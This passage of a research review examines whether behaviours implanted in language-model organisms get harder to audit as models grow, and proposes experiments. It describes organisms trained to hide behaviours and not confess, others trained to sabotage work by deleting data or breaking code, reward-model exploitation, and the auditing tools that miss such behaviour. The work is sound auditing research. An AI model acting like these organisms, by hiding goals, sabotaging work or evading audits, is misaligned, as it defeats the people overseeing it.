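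Even the two Qwen3 models differed in training as well as size. The smaller one was trained partly to imitate larger models, while the 32-billion-parameter model had its own, longer chat training. The researchers also did not adjust training to make the implants equally strong. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting facts works at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, so a stronger implant in the 32-billion-parameter model could have hidden some dilution.

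The choice of layer could have had the opposite effect. The main analysis always uses the middle layer. On two small models, later layers gave more relevant words, while the middle layer was best for steering. If the best layer changes with model size, as it does for evaluation awareness in some model families, the middle layer may work better for one Qwen3 model than the other.

The study's robustness checks are also least complete at the largest size. Minder and colleagues repeated the grading of translated words with two other language models, but left out the false-fact organisms on Qwen3 32B. Agreement among the three graders about which words were relevant was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement on the auditors' final answers was higher, at 0.81.

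Another check suggested that larger models tolerate stronger steering before their text becomes incoherent. This could help an auditor, since stronger steering brings out more of the implant. But the researchers describe using false-fact organisms at 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and bad-advice organisms at 32 billion. The regression did not control for the type of implant, so that may explain the result rather than model size.

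### Why the traces are visible on unrelated text

Surprisingly, a model trained on documents about cake shows traces of baking in its activations even on random web pages. Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every training document is about the same topic, so a model can reduce its prediction error by representing that topic regardless of the text it is given.

To test this, they removed the trace while the organism read. If P is the projection onto the average difference, they replaced the organism's activation h_org with

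P·h_ref + (I − P)·h_org,

where h_ref is the reference model's activation on the same text and I is the identity matrix. This restores the reference model's value along one direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. As a control, they did the same with 64 directions, each the difference between two of the reference model's activations at random tokens.

They ran this test on Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Removing the trace made all three worse at predicting their training documents, and by much more than removing a control direction did. It also made the Llama and Qwen models better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace is overfitting. Gemma got slightly worse on web text, but removing the control directions had about the same effect. The researchers attribute this to larger overall changes in Gemma during fine-tuning.

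If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. When the researchers added between 4,000 and 80,000 web texts to the 40,000 documents about each false fact, the traces faded at a different rate in each model. In Llama 3.2 1B, they fell to the level of the controls with 4,000 web texts, although the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B, some relevant words remained even with 80,000. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no auditor's average grade was above 2.

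These three models are nearly the same size, so model family alone can greatly affect how visible an implant is. Comparing a small model from one family with a large model from another would therefore provide little evidence about the effect of size.

The researchers also compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning on the same three models. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, many times more than an adapter trains, but it left only slightly stronger traces. This is further reason to doubt that the strength of an implant's traces is proportional to the share of parameters trained.

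The ablation and mixing experiments included no model above 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model might overfit less because it can better distinguish baking documents from other text and represent baking only where it is relevant. The trace on unrelated text would then fade with size, even if the model represented the false fact just as strongly in answers about cakes. The two Qwen3 models show no sign of this, but their training sets contained only documents about the false fact, which makes the trace as strong as possible. A difference between sizes might appear only with mixed data.

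### Models trained to describe their own implants

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained model organisms to describe their own implants, so that an auditor can ask a model about its implant directly. They made many organisms from one model, each with a different known behaviour. For example, one mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, and another always chooses the cheapest home.

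The researchers then train one additional LoRA adapter on all of these organisms together, to make each organism describe its own unusual habit when asked. The correct answer differs between organisms, so the adapter can't succeed by learning a single answer. The researchers then attach the adapter to organisms whose behaviours were not in its training data and count how often the descriptions are correct.

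Shenoy and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters on the same five categories of behaviour. With the adapter, the success rate rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. Without it, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. They conclude that the adapter works better in larger models, not that larger models are more likely to report their behaviour on their own. They also consider model size the main reason their adapters generalise better than those in earlier work.

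This trend appears to be the strongest in favour of the cleaner-representation expectation, but each organism has to describe its own implant, and a larger model may be better at that even if the implant is no clearer. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose that an organism succeeds only if its implant is readable and it manages to put the implant into words. If 80% of implants are readable at both sizes, an improvement in description from 47% to 97% would produce these results. So would the same improvement in readability if description succeeded 80% of the time at both sizes.

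The implants may also have differed between model sizes. Shenoy and colleagues report that organisms varied widely in how often they showed their trained behaviours, but publish these rates only for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama 3.3 70B, not for the two smaller Qwen models. If a small model never learned to mention tidal pools, it would have no such behaviour to describe. For most categories, the training conversations came from prompting the original model to act out the behaviour, so larger models may have had better examples to learn from.

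Some evidence suggests the content is readable before anyone adds the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues applied the logit lens to a 14-billion-parameter organism that adds a safety warning to every sentence. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the intermediate layers even without the adapter, but faded before the final layers and so did not reach the answer. With a small adapter in layer 20, the words persisted to the end.

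Very little training was enough to make the 14-billion-parameter model describe its implanted content correctly more often. Adding one fixed vector to a single layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter in one layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. The published tests cover only this model size. Repeating them on the smaller models would help to show whether the implants there are less readable or only harder for those models to describe.

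The 77.3% also applies only to behaviours from the same categories as the training examples. Adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of only about 10% on AuditBench, whose model organisms have different behaviours and were trained not to confess them.

The size comparison also leaves out false alarms. The adapters often attribute behaviours to models that don't have them. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, organisms that deliberately underperform reported doing so in 33% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar organisms without this behaviour. If false alarms become more common as models get larger, the rise in correct descriptions overstates how much an auditor gains.

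### When an organism can report what it has learned

A later experiment comes closer to separating the implant from the model's ability to describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) implanted the same preferences in Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model learned to make choices for 100 characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Every character had five hidden weights on attributes such as price and noise, but the training data contained only the resulting choices. The adapters had rank 8 at every size.

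The researchers inferred the weights behind the organism's choices and correlated them with the true weights to measure how well it had learned the preferences. Then, in a separate conversation, they asked the organism how heavily it had weighed each attribute and correlated its answers with the inferred weights. They call this second correlation faithfulness.

All five models learned the preferences about equally well, with a correlation of around 0.9. Before training, every model above 0.6 billion parameters described its choices better than chance, probably because both the choices and the descriptions followed common sense. Training on arbitrary preferences removed this agreement. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it, and the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their descriptions tended to be the opposite of how they behaved.

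The implants were about equally strong, so the smaller models' failures can't mean that the content was missing. Self-reports can fail even when the implanted content guides almost every choice, so the flat rate below 10% that Shenoy and colleagues found without an adapter is poor evidence that implants in their models were hard to read.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that where a preference is implanted affects how faithfully the model reports it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, training all 40 layers produced unfaithful reports. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more faithful, while training only later layers did not. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it represents the preference early enough for its existing machinery for describing things to use it.

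A separately tuned 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. After 1,000 training steps, it had learned the preferences well (0.82) but described them poorly (0.25). By step 3,000, the faithfulness of its descriptions had risen to 0.83, while its choices had improved only to 0.92. Removing the adapter layer by layer showed that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier between those two steps.

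When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter organism reason before answering, its descriptions stayed comparatively faithful throughout training, without the early collapse. It may have inferred its preferences by reasoning about how it would choose. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that auditors can elicit some content only if they let the model reason before it answers.

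The largest model's advantage may not come from size alone. Qwen3-32B had fuller chat training than the other four models, and the comparison used the same training settings for every size. The researchers repeated the experiment with two Gemma 4 models, E4B and a larger 31-billion-parameter model, trying 15 combinations of settings. Only the larger model ever combined accurate choices with faithful descriptions. Self-report therefore seems to improve above about 14 billion parameters in this task, but the results from these two families don't show whether a probe or an activation difference would improve too.

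### Secret loyalties at three sizes

Researchers have also implanted narrow secret loyalties in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models favour a particular person only under certain conditions. Auditors could talk to the models but not inspect their activations.

Scripted questioning revealed the loyalty only when the auditors already knew whom the model was loyal to. They then detected it in 4 of 50 answers from the largest model, 1 of 50 from the smallest and none from the middle one. An automated auditor that knew both the person and the conditions also distinguished the largest model from its reference model most clearly.

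These results lean towards easier detection in larger models, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend. The largest organism had also learned the loyalty more precisely and showed it less often in the wrong circumstances, while the smallest reference model often gave similar answers without any implant. An auditor comparing conversations might therefore do better at 32 billion parameters because loyal answers are easier to tell apart from ordinary ones, even if the model's internal representation of the loyalty is no clearer.

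### Audits of Anthropic's own models

Two audits show that implants can be found in commercial models, but Anthropic has not published the models' sizes. The audits also differ in too many other ways to show how model size affects detection.

In Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planted objective was to please the system that scores answers in training. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the system's 52 invented flaws, and it also exploited the other five. This suggests it had learned a general objective, not just a list of habits.

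The three successful teams identified the objective by finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. The difficulty of finding it depends more on the amount of data and how openly it discusses the implant than on the number of parameters. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether the objective would have been readable from activations alone in a larger or smaller model.

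Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, planted a more obvious problem in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three organisms to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to evade audits. They mixed these with two benign models and asked a human auditor to tell which were which. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and the auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five correctly.

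On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged sabotage in the individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when it summarised and averaged thousands of them. The benign models also misbehaved fairly often in other ways, so a few clear cases of sabotage hardly affected the averages. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

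This result came from how the agent combined its evidence, though it resembles dilution. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the benign models had behaved as well as the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same implant can therefore be easy or hard to find at a fixed model size, depending on how much other misbehaviour surrounds it.

The table lists the comparisons across sizes, followed by the two audits at undisclosed sizes.

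| Study | Model sizes | Instrument | Trend as size increases | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, false facts | Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | Activation differences and an automated auditor | No clear change | Few facts, and implants of possibly unequal strength |
| Shenoy and colleagues, with adapter | Qwen3, 0.6B, 4B and 14B | The organism's trained description of itself | Easier, from 37.7% to 77.3% | The organism has to describe its own implant |
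| Shenoy and colleagues, without adapter | Qwen3, 0.6B, 4B and 14B | The organism's untrained description of itself | Flat, below 10% | Descriptions can fail when the content is present |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3, five sizes from 0.6B to 32B | The organism's untrained description of itself | Uneven, with recovery only at 32B | Location of the implant and different chat training |
| Secret-loyalty organisms | Qwen2.5, 1.5B, 7B and 32B | Conversation | Slightly easier at 32B | Few samples, and a more precise implant at 32B |
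| Anthropic, hidden objective | Undisclosed | Mainly a search of the training data | No comparison | Access to data that described the implant |
| Treutlein and colleagues, saboteurs | Undisclosed | Automated conversations and human review | No comparison | Sabotage without training to evade audits |

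## How training method and auditor access change results at a fixed size

A trend with model size means little unless it is larger than the differences between models of the same size. AuditBench gives one measure of those differences, because all 56 of its audited organisms run on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues made four organisms for each of 14 behaviours by combining two ways of implanting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it. Averaged over auditing tools, their automated investigator identified the behaviour in 51.3% of audits for the easiest training combination and 22.2% for the hardest. These figures come from the latest version of the paper, and some differ from earlier versions.

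### Four versions of each AuditBench organism

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most answers. Others appear only in particular situations. One organism gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the organisms play the role of a fictional model called PRISM-4.

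Half of the organisms learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. At this stage many organisms confessed. In the blog post announcing AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates on test prompts of about 51% after training on documents and 9% after training on conversations.

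The researchers then collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them as answers that reveal nothing, and trained a second adapter on the result. Supervised training only teaches the organism to imitate the rewritten answers, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) also teaches it to avoid the original confessions. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%.

The easiest organisms to audit were those trained on documents and then supervised against confessing, and the hardest were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. The odds of a successful audit were 3.7 times as high for the first group as for the second. Training on documents may make an organism easier to audit because it teaches the model to write descriptions of its own behaviour. This explanation fits the results of a tool in which a helper model writes many openings for the organism to continue as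 plain text, outside any conversation. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained organisms supervised against confessing, and in 82.6% of audits of document-trained organisms that had KTO instead.

Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified an organism's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When the investigator also had summaries from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through preset scenarios, its successes fell to 37 for animal welfare and rose to 41 for deference, so the choice of tools can change which behaviour is harder to find.

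Sheshadri and colleagues did not equalise how often the organisms showed their implanted behaviour, so some of the 29-point gap may reflect differences in that rate rather than in how well the behaviour was hidden.

### What access to activations added

White-box tools read or change a model's activations, while black-box tools only send it text. AuditBench includes five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

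When model organisms were trained on documents and given supervised training against confession, adding a white-box tool raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they were trained on conversations instead, the tool changed the rate by less than one point. For organisms trained with KTO, the tool lowered the rate by 3.5 points after training on documents and 3.8 after training on conversations. Researchers who tested only one of these recipes could have concluded that white-box tools help, make no difference or do harm when auditing a 70-billion-parameter model.

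Some gains are much larger than the averages. One organism expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. In the easiest version of this organism, the investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 with a black-box tool that supplies the first words of the organism's answers.

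For the organism that flatters Anthropic's researchers, the investigator succeeded with a tool that has the organism write the user's side of a conversation. No white-box tool helped. The organism invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how it treated people from different companies. When the organism had supervised training against confession, the tool exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 audits after training on documents and 14 of 16 after training on conversations.

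### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. They found that good results on this test often did not lead to better audits, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator had to write its own openings, it found only about 15% of the document-trained behaviours that the version with a helper model reliably exposed.

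Other tools misled the investigator. Steering an organism towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's overall success rate fell to 22.3%, from 35.5% with chat alone.

The investigator also missed the significance of good evidence. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

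The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of tools. For now, an implant could become more readable in a larger model without audits succeeding more often. Audits could also succeed more often without the implant becoming more readable, if researchers switched to a better investigator and a larger model at the same time.

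### Why AuditBench contains no size comparison

Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second set of organisms on Qwen 3 14B, using the same methods and data. They checked that these organisms showed their behaviours and rarely confessed, but did not run the investigator on them. AuditBench therefore says nothing about whether the same behaviours are easier to find at 14 or 70 billion parameters. (The blog post gives the second model as Qwen3-32B, but the paper and later users of the organisms give it as the 14-billion-parameter model.)

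Auditing the second set now would not settle the question, because the implants may differ in strength between the two sets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 of the Qwen organisms before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, an organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model. No one has run the same check on the Llama organisms, so the relative strength of the two sets is unknown.

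*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeats the AuditBench training for four behaviours on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. The training settings differ between the two models, so using these pairs to study size would also require checking that each behaviour is equally strong in both models.

The organisms also changed between versions of AuditBench. While reviewing audits, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some organisms finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. The fault appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from KTO organisms. They traced it to the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected organisms and repeated every experiment.

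Using chat alone, the investigator now succeeds 35.5% of the time, compared with about 37% in the blog post. The change is small, but scores from the two versions still shouldn't be ranked together. For example, the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues report for introspection adapters came from the earlier organisms, so it does not show that the adapters beat the best tool in the new version, which scored 58.0%.

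### Matching how often organisms show the behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues set out to control for how often organisms show the implanted behaviour, which AuditBench does not do, by comparing organisms that show the same behaviour about equally often. They implanted the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, each in two models with about 1 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

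They trained on documents, on conversations, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer one answer in each pair it is shown. They used each of these with and without unrelated data, which made six methods. In a seventh, integrated training, they put the implant into the DPO stage of OLMo's ordinary chat training, where the altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data. They ran the same stage on Gemma. Integrated training is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident in a commercial model.

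A language model judged whether each organism's answers on the relevant topic showed the behaviour. The researchers matched the rates of the behaviour by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of training, then measured them again on 435 new prompts. The final rates were about 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. With 435 prompts, a rate of 30% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so differences of a few points between organisms could be due to chance.

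On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the organisms in the main results showed their implanted behaviour at most 1% of the time. The researchers also asked a language model to guess the implant from the organisms' ordinary answers alone. It did fairly well on OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the researchers left the document-trained submarine organisms out of the main results.

The researchers needed different amounts of training data to get equal expression of the implanted content from each training method. For the cake facts in OLMo, they used 960 documents, 2,688 preference pairs or 3,584 conversations, not counting unrelated data. Researchers comparing model sizes must also choose between equal amounts of training data and equal expression.

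### How readable the matched organisms were

In the main test, an activation oracle described how the organism's activations differed from a reference model's on prompts unrelated to the implant, and a language model guessed the behaviour from these descriptions. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time on average for the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly, and 10.8% of the time for those with integrated training.

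The researchers also trained 96 student models. Each began as a clean model and learned from the answers of a teacher, usually one of the trained organisms. Teacher and student always came from different model families, because models with a common origin can pass on traits through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. The researchers matched each student's expression rate to its teacher's.

| Organisms | Activation-oracle success |
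|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after their chat training | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's normal answers, so it can learn the behaviour without that style. However, the oracle read students comparatively well when their teachers were following a prompt and had no implant in their weights. These students also tended to show their behaviour more often in unrelated conversations, which may explain why they were easier to read.

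Chance in training seems to matter much less than method. Retraining the OLMo cake organisms with the data in three different orders hardly changed the results, although the cake facts were difficult to read in most versions, which left little room for variation. The source of the data had a clearer effect. Submarine organisms trained on newly generated examples were harder to read with the logit lens and steering than those trained on rewritten existing examples, although their expression rates were about the same.

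Model family also affected the results. OLMo and Gemma, both with about 1 billion parameters, gave similar rankings of the training methods for Italian food but substantially different ones for the cake facts.

Even neighbouring layers can give opposite rankings. For the OLMo submarine organisms, the researchers applied the logit lens to the difference in activations and added up the probabilities of words related to the implant. Of the five organisms, the one trained only on submarine conversations had the lowest total at the second-to-last layer (0.3%) and the highest at the last layer (69%).

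### Mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues found that adding web text to the training data weakened the traces of an implant. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect when they compared model organisms trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data in eight cases on OLMo. Adding the unrelated data substantially lowered the activation oracle's success in two cases, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The logit lens results leaned towards lower readability, but many were too weak to distinguish from noise.

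The results may disagree partly because Szablewski and colleagues held the expression rate constant, while Minder and colleagues held the number of implant documents constant. A weaker implant may therefore account for part of the fading Minder and colleagues saw. To reach the same expression rate with mixed data, Szablewski and colleagues sometimes had to train on more of the implant. Their mixed DPO organism for the cake facts was trained on about 6,750 cake pairs, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. But the mixed organism trained on documents needed fewer cake documents than the unmixed one, so the difference in what the groups held constant cannot fully explain the disagreement. The two groups also used different tools to read the implant.

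Mixing general chat data into training can even leave its own trace. Wang and colleagues trained organisms on Llama 3.1 8B with and without such data. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the organism's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. For example, one chat dataset contained a lot of formatted text, and organisms trained with it used bullet lists in 11.1% of their reasoning, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

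### Differences that remain at equal expression rates

Wang and colleagues tested 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* for general knowledge and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of it, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Their damaged cake organism fits this pattern, since it was harder to read than another organism with the same expression rate.

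This pattern could produce a false trend with size. If the same fine-tuning damages a small model more than a large one, the logit lens would work better on the large model even if size had no direct effect on how clearly a model represents the implant. Correcting for damage is difficult because the relationship between damage and what a lens reveals depends on the implant. Wang and colleagues also trained organisms with biases in medical reasoning, all on Llama 3.1 8B, and audited 163 of them with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. The lens revealed more about a racial bias in organisms that kept more medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a gender bias in organisms that kept better chat quality (−0.40).

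Two organisms can also express a behaviour equally often even though one has a noticeably larger weight change for an auditor to find. Wang and colleagues scaled down the adapter of an organism with an age bias, replacing W + BA with W + qBA. At q = 0.8, the organism showed the bias as often as at full strength, although the change to its weights was a fifth smaller. The rate fell below their threshold only at q = 0.6.

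### With and without a reference model

The white-box tools in AuditBench examine the model organism without a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles and the logit lens with and without one. Wherever the results were strong enough to compare, the tools did better with the reference model.

Access to the reference model can greatly change what an auditor finds. For the OLMo organism trained only on submarine conversations, the logit lens gave submarine-related words 69% of the probability at the last layer when applied to the difference between the organism's activations and the reference model's, but only about 0.001% when applied to the organism's activations alone. Without the subtraction, the lens mostly showed what the model was about to write on an unrelated subject.

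Access to a reference model also affects whether training methods appear to differ. Activation oracles succeeded far more often on Italian-food organisms trained with some methods than with others when a reference model was available, but about equally often for every method when it wasn't.

The choice of reference model also affects results. Szablewski and colleagues usually subtracted an ancestor, the model before its DPO stage. They also tried a sibling, which had gone through an ordinary DPO stage without the implant. The two references often gave similar results with activation oracles and steering, but very different ones with the logit lens.

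A model developer has earlier versions of its own models, but these may not be suitable for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models (the most advanced commercial ones) have no natural reference. If an unwanted behaviour arose in pretraining, every later version may share it, and subtracting one version from another would remove the evidence. If it developed over a long period of chat training, an earlier version would lack the behaviour but would also differ in everything else the model had learned since.

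The second problem may be manageable for a narrow implant, since Minder and colleagues' auditors did nearly as well when the model they subtracted was a base model that had not yet had any chat training. The low success on integrated organisms is less encouraging. Szablewski and colleagues compared all organisms of a family with the same ancestor, so the difference included the ordinary effects of the DPO stage even for the organisms that were easy to read. The integrated ones were probably harder to read because of the way the implant entered training.

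Kane and colleagues offer a partial substitute for a reference model. They train a small random share of an adapter on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, then measure how readily the model learns it. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer trainable parameters. Training 10% to 20% of the adapter distinguished the seven AuditBench organisms from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the examples showed behaviours that were only related to the implanted ones.

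That test still relied on the original model for comparison. In another, Kane and colleagues compared different behaviours within one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was already known to sometimes claim falsely that it had run code. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adapter produced 64% of the effect of training all of it, but it produced none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. An auditor can therefore do without a reference model, but only by starting with a list of suspected behaviours.

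### Comparing testbeds of different sizes

Comparing results from different testbeds can misleadingly suggest that a seventyfold increase in model size makes almost no difference to how often activation oracles succeed. They succeeded 41.1% of the time on the directly trained organisms of Szablewski and colleagues, which have about 1 billion parameters. They were the best white-box tool in the earlier version of AuditBench, at 70 billion parameters, and Shenoy and colleagues give the best white-box tool's success rate as 44%.

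The AuditBench investigator could chat with the organism as well as use the oracle, and it could make ten guesses. It succeeded about 37% of the time without an oracle. In the 1-billion-parameter test, the language model saw only the oracle's descriptions and made a single guess, but the oracle had access to a reference model. The behaviours, training methods and expression rates also differed. With so many differences, comparing the two percentages tells us little about the effect of size, and that would be true even if they were far apart.

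By a rough calculation, the effect of model size on the success rate would have to be about 33 percentage points to be distinguishable, at the usual 95% level, from the effect of the training recipe. If the success rates for the four AuditBench recipes were evenly spaced between 22.2% and 51.3%, their standard deviation would be about 12 points. Suppose two research groups each choose a recipe independently from a population with that spread, and one uses a larger model. The choice of recipe alone would give the difference between their results a standard deviation of 12√2, or 17 points, and the 95% threshold is about twice that. Adding more organisms to either testbed would not lower the threshold, because all the organisms in a testbed would share its recipe.

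## Experiments that could decide between the two expectations

If the choice of training recipe can move audit success by 30 points, researchers can measure the effect of model size only by using the same recipes, equally strong implants, and the same auditor at every size. No published experiment appears to do all of this.

### One model family at seven sizes

The Qwen2.5 chat models are a good starting point because they come in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Wu and Wei have already measured how easily probes read natural concepts in this family. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have the same width, which helps separate the effect of width from other effects of model size.

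Mixing model families would be risky because differences between them could hide an effect of size. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) looked for backdoors (behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off) by feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts. This set off the backdoor in 7.0% of attempts on a Qwen-3 model, 4.3% on a Mistral model and none on a Gemma-3 model. Success showed no clear relationship with size across the six models, but such large differences between families could easily have hidden one.

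The dilution argument starts from the adapter's share of the parameters, so the experiment should vary that share separately from size. One set of organisms uses the same adapter rank at every size, and the other uses a rank proportional to width. For a square weight matrix, the numbers would be:

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Adapter's share at rank 56 | Rank that keeps the share at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
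| 0.5B | 896 | 12.5% | 14 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 7.3% | 24 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 5.5% | 32 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 3.1% | 56 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 2.2% | 80 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 2.2% | 80 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 1.4% | 128 |

If implants get harder to find at constant rank but not at constant share, the adapter's share is the likely cause. If they get harder to find in both sets, the cause is probably something else, such as a larger model representing more unrelated content. The constant that multiplies the adapter should be inversely proportional to the rank. Otherwise, according to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a higher rank would itself produce a bigger change.

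Researchers could implant 16 behaviours at each size, once with documents and once with conversations, using two random seeds for each. That would make 64 organisms per size and adapter rule, or 832 in total, because the two rules coincide at 7 billion parameters. Training the document half on the usual 40 million tokens each would take about 1,350 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. Many academic groups could afford this, though running the audits would add to the cost.

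### Making the implants equally strong

The same training data can produce implants of very different strength in different models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports on emergent misalignment in 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code. The larger models became more misaligned (the correlation with size was 0.67), while the smallest hardly changed. An auditor would probably find the misalignment more easily in the larger models simply because they showed more of it.

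Researchers can equalise expression without changing the data by scaling each adapter down after training, as Wang and colleagues did. Researchers would train every organism a little too strongly, then reduce the factor q in W + qBA until the organism shows its behaviour on half of the relevant prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The target should be well below the organism's full-strength rate, because near full strength the weight change can shrink by a fifth without any drop in expression.

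Scaling needs no retraining, so researchers could also audit the same organisms at a rate of 25%. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing several expression levels because they had only one level per behaviour and could not isolate the effect of expression on readability.

Some behaviours may be too hard for the smallest model to learn. Researchers would have to drop these at every size, which would limit the results to fairly simple implants.

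Training could damage the small models more than the large ones, even if all of them express the implanted content equally. Researchers should therefore also compare each organism with its original model on general knowledge, chat quality and written reasoning, three of the checks that Wang and colleagues propose. They should not equalise another of those checks, the share of words related to the implant that an auditor can extract from activation differences, because it is part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

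### Keeping the auditor the same

Patchscope and introspection adapters may work better on larger models because the model organism itself does part of the reading. A separately trained reader can also perform unevenly across model sizes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested readers that put activations into words. A reader trained on the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, but it did noticeably worse for the largest model, which could look like dilution in a comparison of sizes.

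The main tools should therefore use simple arithmetic, and the same outside language model should interpret all the results. If the auditor has a reference model, Diff Mining is a natural choice because it compares output scores, the Qwen2.5 models share a vocabulary, and its output has the same form whatever the model's width. Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts, 30 token positions in each and the top 100 tokens. Without a reference model, the auditor could apply the logit lens to the organism alone.

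The outside model should have open weights, so nobody can change or withdraw it during the experiment. Wang and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B, which they chose after comparing several open-weight candidates with GPT-5 on a few organisms. Because investigators often miss good evidence, researchers should also score each tool's raw output.

Every organism also needs an audit by chat alone, as a baseline for measuring what each tool adds. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger language models are better at concealing knowledge, so chat could become less useful as models grow, even if their activations stay just as readable.

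### Five measurements at each size

The first measurement is the activation shift relative to the length of the activation:

s = ‖δ‖ / E‖h‖,

where δ is the average difference between the organism's and the reference model's activations on ordinary texts, and h is the organism's activation. Patchscope's rescaling of δ, which *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also describes, discards the very number that the dilution argument is about, so researchers have to record it beforehand.

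Noise makes the shift look longer than it is, especially in wide models. If the difference varies from text to text with standard deviation τ in each of d dimensions, the noise left after averaging over n texts adds about dτ²/n to the squared length of δ. For the same τ and n, this is about nine times as large at a width of 8,192 as at 896. Researchers can avoid this bias by calculating δ separately on two halves of the texts and taking the inner product of the two results, because the noise in the halves is independent and cancels on average.

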